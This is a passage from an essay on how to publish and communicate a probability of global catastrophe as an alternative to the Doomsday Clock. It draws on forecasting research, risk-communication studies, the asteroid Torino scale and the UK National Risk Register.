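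Better near-term forecasts may be very valuable even if nobody can forecast events in 2100. Tetlock and colleagues cite research in which training improved short-range accuracy by 8 to 12% and selecting superforecasters improved it by 25 to 40%. An official deciding this week whether to put missiles on alert could benefit from that improvement. This is a stronger argument for a forecasting service than for a headline probability of catastrophe, but the same people could run both.

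The critics are right that an estimate of extinction from AI is too weak, by itself, to justify a costly restriction. Their argument applies less to a probability that a tenth of humanity will die from any cause, because nuclear war and pandemics have partial records, known mechanisms and near misses. None of these is as informative as the data on asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain the method and evidence behind each forecast, not to stop publishing. Any replacement for the Clock should include such an explanation.

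### Levels, rankings and changes

The figure's absolute level is its least reliable part, so it should guide only decisions that would stay the same if the true probability were a tenth as high. If the published annual probability is 0.5%, a government can spend $100 million on a safeguard that would prevent a $1 trillion loss that year, because the safeguard would be worth up to $500 million even at 0.05%. The government should want better evidence before spending $3 billion, which could be justified at 0.5% but not at 0.05%.

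Rankings of hazards are somewhat more stable, since AI's share of the risk hardly changed between the two formats of the public survey. In the XPT, both the specialists and the superforecasters thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. But for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters ranked nuclear war first and the specialists ranked AI first. A ranking is therefore most useful when both groups agree on it for the same event.

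Changes over time are the most useful, provided the same people answer the same question. If a panel's figures are always ten times too high, a doubling still means its members think the danger has doubled. The change has to be larger than the panel's usual variation from one uneventful week to the next, and it should follow from events whose effect the panel estimated beforehand. Otherwise the forecasters may just be reacting to the tone of the news. Even if a change meets both conditions, the publisher can't prove that the danger changed, only that the panel revised its view consistently and for reasons it had already stated.

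### Checks to publish with the measure

The publisher should release these results every year, including the embarrassing ones:

- The panel's scores on all resolved questions, beside the scores of the no-change rule and the trend. Scores for forecasts one, five and ten years ahead should appear separately.
- The number of rare events that happened compared with the number the panel expected. If it gave 0.5% to each of 600 independent events, about three should have happened. If none did, it was probably exaggerating, since there was only a 5% chance of that.
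- The share of forecasters whose first answers contradicted each other, for example by giving ten years a lower risk than five.
- The change in the median when part of the panel answered again after two weeks, and the difference between percentages and odds.
- At least one estimate made by another method, by people who hadn't seen the panel's figure.
- The events that the panel said in advance would change its estimate, how far it expected to move, and how far it did.
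- The correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of catastrophe, even if it remains zero.
- The exact wording of every question, with a log of changes in method or membership and of mistakes like the one the Forecasting Research Institute corrected in its LEAP report.

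## Present the number to the public and to governments

Most people won't read a list of test results and will see only a headline, a number and perhaps a picture. The Clock is hard to beat in that format because people can see that a minute and a half before midnight is bad without needing statistics. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2024 Annual Report*, people view the Clock statement more than a million times every year. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *89 Seconds to Midnight* (2025) counts nearly 12,000 media stories in the days after the January 2023 setting.

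A headline that read only "0.3%" would do much worse, because it leaves out the event and the period, and many people would think there is nothing to worry about. If it referred to a 0.3% chance in one year that a tenth of humanity dies, that would be equivalent to about 2.5 million deaths a year on average.

### Does the Clock change what people do?

The evidence on this is scarce, and the few studies that use the Clock weren't designed to answer the question. The economist Joel Slemrod used its settings to measure how threatened Americans felt by nuclear war, reasoning that people who expect a war have less reason to save (Slemrod 1986). In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), he reports a large and statistically significant effect on private saving, but doesn't treat the tests as conclusive. They also can't separate the effect of the Clock from that of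 the news behind it, since a Soviet bomb test might have changed how much people saved even if nobody had seen the Clock.

Two researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system, compared the Clock's settings with death rates in the United States. When the hand was closer to midnight, more people died of Alzheimer's disease, suicide, accidents, and alcohol and drug disorders, but fewer died of cancer, HIV and diabetes. The hand has moved mostly towards midnight since 1991, so it will correlate with almost any death rate that has risen or fallen steadily since then. The researchers describe the study as a first step and know of no earlier work on the Clock and health.

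Researchers could run a better test fairly cheaply by randomly assigning people to see the Clock, a probability, both or neither. A month later, they would ask what people remember, how worried they are and whether they have done anything about the risk. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, so we don't know whether the Clock's fame leads to useful action, or whether a probability would lead to less.

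### Percentages, frequencies and words

There is much more research on how people read risks, nearly all of it from medicine. In experiments on showing people their risk from COVID-19, percentages were the clearest format, because readers differed least in how large they thought the risk was. The same risk seemed smallest as a percentage, larger as "x out of 100", larger again as "x out of 1,000", and largest as "1 in x". *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* therefore suggests giving both a percentage and a frequency with a large denominator.

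The evidence on "1 in x" is mixed. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* summarises a 2007 review in which people judged an event less likely when its probability was given as a ratio in small numbers, such as 1 in 10, than when the same ratio was given in larger numbers. The COVID-19 experiments went down only to 1 in 10,000, and neither source tested formats for the risk of civilisation ending. A publisher can't assume that any format is neutral, so giving the probability in two formats is a reasonable precaution.

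The 2007 review also supports always using the same denominator, as forecasters should in their own answers. Suppose a publisher announces a risk of 5 in 1,000 one year and 55 in 10,000 the next. The risk has risen by a tenth, but a hurried reader may notice only that 5 has become 55. If the publisher uses 10,000 in both years, the figures are 50 and 55.

Readers also need to know whose risk a number describes. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* recommends "every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which doesn't specify whose chance it is or over what period. Readers may also confuse the chance of a global catastrophe with their own chance of dying in it. If the annual probability is 0.5% and the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, an average person's chance of dying in it each year is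 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

People can compare that personal figure with their risk of dying on the roads. About 1 in 8,500 Americans dies that way each year, so the catastrophe would be roughly four times as dangerous to an average person. Such comparisons help because few people can say whether an unfamiliar percentage is high or low. *What Is My Cancer Risk?* gives the example of a 7% lifetime risk of breast cancer, which is hard to judge without knowing other women's risk. But the comparison with road deaths conveys little beyond the size of the risk, because road deaths happen every year and leave society intact, while a catastrophe would probably not happen in a given year and could ruin the lives of those who survived it.

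Words communicate probability less well than numbers do. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviews 33 studies of how people understand terms such as "rare" and "common". The average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% between studies, and that of "common" from 34% to 71%. On European drug labels, "rare" officially means that a side effect occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 users, so even the lowest of those averages is at least 70 times too high. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials and likewise found that people thought side effects were more likely when they read a word instead of a number. In 10 of the 12 groups that researchers asked, most people preferred numbers, with or without words.

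An official list of probability terms is too coarse for very small probabilities. British intelligence analysts use the PHIA yardstick, in which "remote chance" covers everything up to about 5%. A panel could raise its estimate of the annual probability of catastrophe from 0.05% to 4%, an eightyfold increase, and still call it a "remote chance".

In experiments published in 2020, including one on the BBC News website, the psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that people noticed when a number was presented as uncertain but trusted the number and its source only slightly less. Most of the loss came from verbal statements of uncertainty rather than numerical ranges. The experiments used measured figures such as unemployment. A range from 0.1% to 1.5% around a panel's opinion is much wider and may reduce trust more. Publishers sometimes leave out a range for fear of losing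 trust, but hiding this one would lose them far more when a journalist found out.

### A dial for small probabilities

A picture has to make changes visible, and an ordinary dial can't do this for small probabilities. On a half-circle gauge running from 0 to 100%, a rise in the annual risk from 0.1% to 1% would turn the needle by only 1.6 degrees, though it would mean about 7.5 million more deaths a year on average. The Metaculus dial has the same problem.

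On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold change moves the needle by the same amount. If the gauge starts at 0.001% and ends at 100%, it covers five tenfold steps of 36 degrees each. For a probability p, written as a fraction, the angle is

36 × (5 + log₁₀ p)

| Annual probability | Angle on a linear gauge | Angle on a logarithmic gauge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.002° | 0° |
| 0.01% | 0.02° | 36° |
| 0.1% | 0.2° | 72° |
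| 0.5% | 0.9° | 97° |
| 1% | 1.8° | 108° |
| 10% | 18° | 144° |
| 100% | 180° | 180° |

The rise from 0.1% to 1% now turns the needle by 36 degrees, which is easy to see. A rise from 0.50% to 0.55% turns it by 1.5 degrees, which is suitably small for a change that may be noise.

The logarithmic gauge can also mislead people. At 0.5% the needle is past the middle, so someone who reads it as a linear gauge will think catastrophe is more likely than not. The needle moves as far between 0.001% and 0.01% as between 10% and 100%, although the first change adds about 75,000 deaths on average and the second almost 750 million. The scale can't include zero, so someone has to choose where it begins, and that choice affects the needle's position. If it began at 0.0001% instead, the same 0.5% would appear at 111 degrees.

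The publisher should keep the ends of the gauge's scale permanently fixed, print the probability at every step, and put the current figure in large type beside the needle. It should test the gauge on ordinary readers before releasing it. If many of them read 0.5% as "more than half", a simple line graph of past figures with a labelled axis would be safer.

### The asteroid that didn't come

Astronomers have published probabilities of disaster for decades. Their main tool for the public is the Torino scale, which the International Astronomical Union adopted in 1999. It rates a possible impact from 0 to 10 by its likelihood and the damage it would do. NASA's *Torino Scale* lists the response each level deserves. At level 1, the public has no cause for concern. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. It deserves attention from the public and officials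 if the encounter is less than ten years away. At level 7, governments should start planning together.

The first version of the Torino scale for asteroid risk frightened people, which its creator, Richard Binzel, called "the opposite of what was intended". MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* explains that astronomers kept the calculations but changed the description of levels 2 to 4 from "meriting concern" to meriting "attention by astronomers". The new descriptions also state that further observations will most likely reduce the rating to zero. According to Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*, Donald Yeomans of NASA had complained that the public saw NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw it the next. He compared this to hurricane forecasting, where Miami may be a target while the storm is far out in the Atlantic, and forecasters can rule it out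 later.

The new wording had its biggest test in early 2025, which Borzych (2025) describes in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA. A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid, about 60 metres wide, on 27 December 2024, and the first calculations gave it roughly a 0.05% chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. The chance passed 1% in late January, which put the asteroid at level 3, and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Two days later it had fallen below 1%, and by 24 February it was 0.004% (NASA, *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025).

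The calculations were sound throughout, although the rise and fall can look like a mistake followed by a retreat. Suppose, with simplified figures, that an asteroid could pass anywhere along a line a million kilometres long. The Earth, nearly 13,000 kilometres wide, covers 1.3% of the line. The asteroid's path stays the same, but better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres with the Earth still on it, so the chance of a hit rises to 3.2%. Another night of observations shortens the line until it no longer includes the Earth, and the chance falls to zero.

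Most correct warnings of this kind will look like false alarms. When the chance of impact is 3.1%, there is a 96.9% chance that later observations will reduce it to zero. Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* points out that the level 3 description had predicted the fall. Borzych reports that journalists kept asking why the number was changing, though he judges the episode a success with the public overall. The European Space Agency had advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of a miss.

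The asteroid's chance of hitting the Moon later rose to 4.3%, but new observations in February 2026 ruled out that impact too. NASA (2026) explained that the estimate changed because the asteroid's position was better known, not because its orbit had shifted. A publisher of catastrophe forecasts could include a similar explanation with every revision, because readers need to know whether the world has become more dangerous or forecasters have learned more about an existing danger.

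Catastrophe forecasters have a harder time explaining their estimates than astronomers do. New telescope observations can reduce an asteroid's impact probability to zero within a week, but no comparable observation can settle whether a nuclear war is coming. Nearly every one-year forecast will also look like a false alarm when the year ends. If the annual probability is 0.5%, there will be about 199 years without a catastrophe for every year with one. The publisher should include the chance that nothing happens in the first announcement, because mentioning it only after a quiet year could look like an excuse.

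The Torino scale is a weaker model for combining probability with damage. An impact that is certain but would cause only local destruction is level 8, while a serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe is level 6 or 7. A 5% chance of killing a billion people could rank below the certain destruction of a small town, although its expected death toll is 50 million. A publisher whose definition of catastrophe already fixes the death toll doesn't need to combine probability with damage.

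### Britain's National Risk Register

The British government publishes probabilities for dozens of disasters at once. Its latest list, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and is mainly for people who plan for emergencies, including those in businesses and charities. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. For each risk, officials imagine the worst version that is still plausible, then score its likelihood and its impact from 1 to 5. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the likelihood bands:

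| Score | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

Each boundary is five times the one before, so the scale is effectively logarithmic. A severe pandemic scores 4 for likelihood, meaning 5 to 25%, and 5 for impact, meaning "catastrophic". In this scenario, up to half the population falls ill, which is far milder than a tenth of humanity dying, so the 5 to 25% can't be used directly in a measure of global catastrophe.

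Bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they also hide changes. A risk can rise from 0.21% to 0.99% without a new score, while a rise from 0.99% to 1.01% increases the score. The highest score starts at only 25% because all the risks on the list are fairly unlikely, as the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* for an earlier edition explained. Someone who sees "5 out of 5" may well assume near certainty.

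Officials also use different periods, estimating the chance of accidents and natural disasters over five years but the chance of deliberate attacks over two, because malicious threats change faster. An annual risk of 0.5% comes to 2.5% over five years and just under 1% over two, so it would score 3 as an accident and 2 as an attack. Using different periods is sensible for planners who know the rule, but a public measure that compares accidental with deliberate pandemics should use one period for both.

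The register's best feature is its explanations. According to the 2026 guide, the impact score for the loss of drinking water rose because further analysis showed much greater effects on essential services than officials had expected, and the worldwide IT outage of July 2024 prompted a new entry on digital failures. The guide also suggests preparations for six of the risks, such as plans for long staff absences in a pandemic.

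### What officials need

Governments need a different document from the public one. Astronomers already have two scales for asteroid threats, the Torino scale and the technical Palermo scale, which journalists use less often, according to *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*. For catastrophe forecasts, though, the government version shouldn't be more technical, because policymakers struggle with forecasts that consist only of probabilities, as Ruhl observed. They need to know which events lead to the disaster, what would change the forecast and what they can do.

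As an invented example, suppose the annual probability is 0.50%, and the panel thinks a $200 million improvement to missile-warning systems would cut it to 0.48% for one year. That would save about 166,000 lives on average, at $1,200 each. If the true danger and the reduction are both a tenth of what the panel thinks, the cost is $12,000 per life, still far below what rich countries spend to save a life on their roads. An official can therefore defend the spending to a finance ministry even if she doesn't believe the 0.50%, but to do so she needs estimates of the reduction and its cost.

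Officials may also ignore any risk below some informal threshold, often 1%. It is probably best to agree on the threshold beforehand and lower it for more damaging disasters. If a ministry acts on a 1% chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, it is acting on an average loss of 10,000 lives. A disaster that would kill 830 million people has the same average loss at a chance of about 0.0012%. Few ministries would accept a threshold that low, but a flat 1% rule makes no sense for disasters of such different sizes.

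Asteroid agencies have thresholds like this. When the chance of impact reaches 1%, NASA must notify other parts of the American government, and an international network must notify the United Nations. A separate group considers planning a space mission if the asteroid is also larger than 50 metres and the impact is less than 50 years away. 2024 YR4 met these conditions, but the group chose to wait for more observations because little time would be lost. Having the notification rule ready helped when a new administration took office on 20 January 2025, days before the asteroid reached level 3 on the Torino scale, with staff who didn't know the procedures.

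### When to publish, and what to leave out

A full review each January, with a shorter update every three months, would keep the measure in the news without encouraging people to check it constantly. Asteroid probabilities can change daily because new measurements arrive every night, but a panel's opinion doesn't improve that fast. The publisher also needs a rule for emergencies, written in advance so that it is harder to accuse it of timing updates for effect. It might promise a new figure within three days of certain events, such as fighting between the forces of two nuclear powers, and whenever the forecasters' median for the coming year doubles.

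During the 2024 YR4 episode, NASA said little at first because it didn't want to dramatise a risk that would probably vanish, while the European agency published sooner. A few news outlets took NASA's silence for a lack of interest. One newspaper redrew an amateur's map of possible impact sites to include countries that weren't on the original. NASA has since considered approving basic facts for release in advance. A panel could likewise prepare a page in advance with the current figure, the previous one, the definition and the date of the next update, so that reporters have something accurate to copy while the forecasters work.

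Every change should be reported in percentage points before any ratio is given. A rise from 0.5% to 0.6% is an increase of 0.1 percentage points, or a fifth, and journalists will put the fifth in the headline unless the percentage-point figure is easier to find.

The figure will be more credible if its publisher doesn't campaign. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives advocacy groups outreach materials before each announcement and suggests ways to use the Clock in their work, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. In 2025 it also worked with a media organisation that held three workshops for activists on interviews, opinion articles and local coverage. This is normal for an organisation that wants fewer nuclear weapons, and it helps explain the Clock's reach. But it would be a mistake for the publisher of a probability, because sceptics would suspect it of picking a number to suit the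 campaign. Even a publisher that doesn't campaign has a reason to prefer alarming figures if alarming news brings it subscribers and donors.

To guard against this, the forecasters could finalize the figure before fundraisers and press officers see it, and the publisher could send the same material to critics and campaigners at the same time. Campaigners could still use the result. The publisher would lose some of the Clock's free publicity and may need a partner with a large audience, such as a broadcaster or a weather service, to replace it.

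Some details should stay secret. A report on which pathogen would be hardest to contain could help a terrorist. Astronomers who debated whether to publish asteroid risks chose complete openness, though, because publishing the risk of an impact can't make one more likely. The British register comes from a classified assessment and leaves out some highly sensitive subjects. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* notes that an earlier edition described possible attacks on the country and its allies without scoring their likelihood or impact. But governments can disclose more over time. The National's *New government register lists most serious threats posed to the UK* (2023) reports that the 2023 edition included some previously classified information and listed the malicious use of drones publicly for the first time.

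A catastrophe panel could follow a similar policy, publishing the probability of a deliberate pandemic but not how someone might cause one or which safeguards the panel considers weakest. But secrecy makes it easy to hide bad reasoning, so the publisher should state that it has withheld something and let a few outside reviewers with suitable clearance read the whole argument. They could then report whether the published figure follows from it.

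### A specimen statement

All the figures and events in this example are invented.

> The panel puts the chance of a global catastrophe beginning in 2028 at 0.6%, or 60 in 10,000. A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, within five years. The figure was 0.5% last January. The panel raised it because Russia and the United States broke off talks on new warhead limits in August, and it had announced beforehand that this would add about 0.1 percentage points. When nothing important happens, the figure usually moves by less than 0.05 points. Nuclear war accounts for 0.35%, up from 0.25%. Pathogens account for 0.12%, AI for 0.08% and everything else for 0.05%, all unchanged. Half the forecasters gave answers between 0.1% and 1.5%. The median was 1.2% among domain experts and 0.3% among superforecasters, and the average of all answers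 was 1.4% because a few were very high. The panel puts the chance of a global catastrophe by the end of 2127 at 25%, the same as last year, and expects the yearly risk to fall eventually. New warhead limits would lower this year's figure to about 0.5%. Fighting between Russian and American forces would raise it to about 2%, and the panel would publish a new figure within three days. Nobody can test the figure directly, and the true danger could be ten times higher or lower. Last year the panel also forecast 200 smaller events, each with a chance of about 1%. It expected two to happen, and three did. The panel has withheld part of its reasoning about pathogens because it could help an attacker, but three outside reviewers have read that part and agree that it supports the published figure. The next regular update is on 12 April. A separate report for governments compares the cost and likely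 effect of nine precautions.
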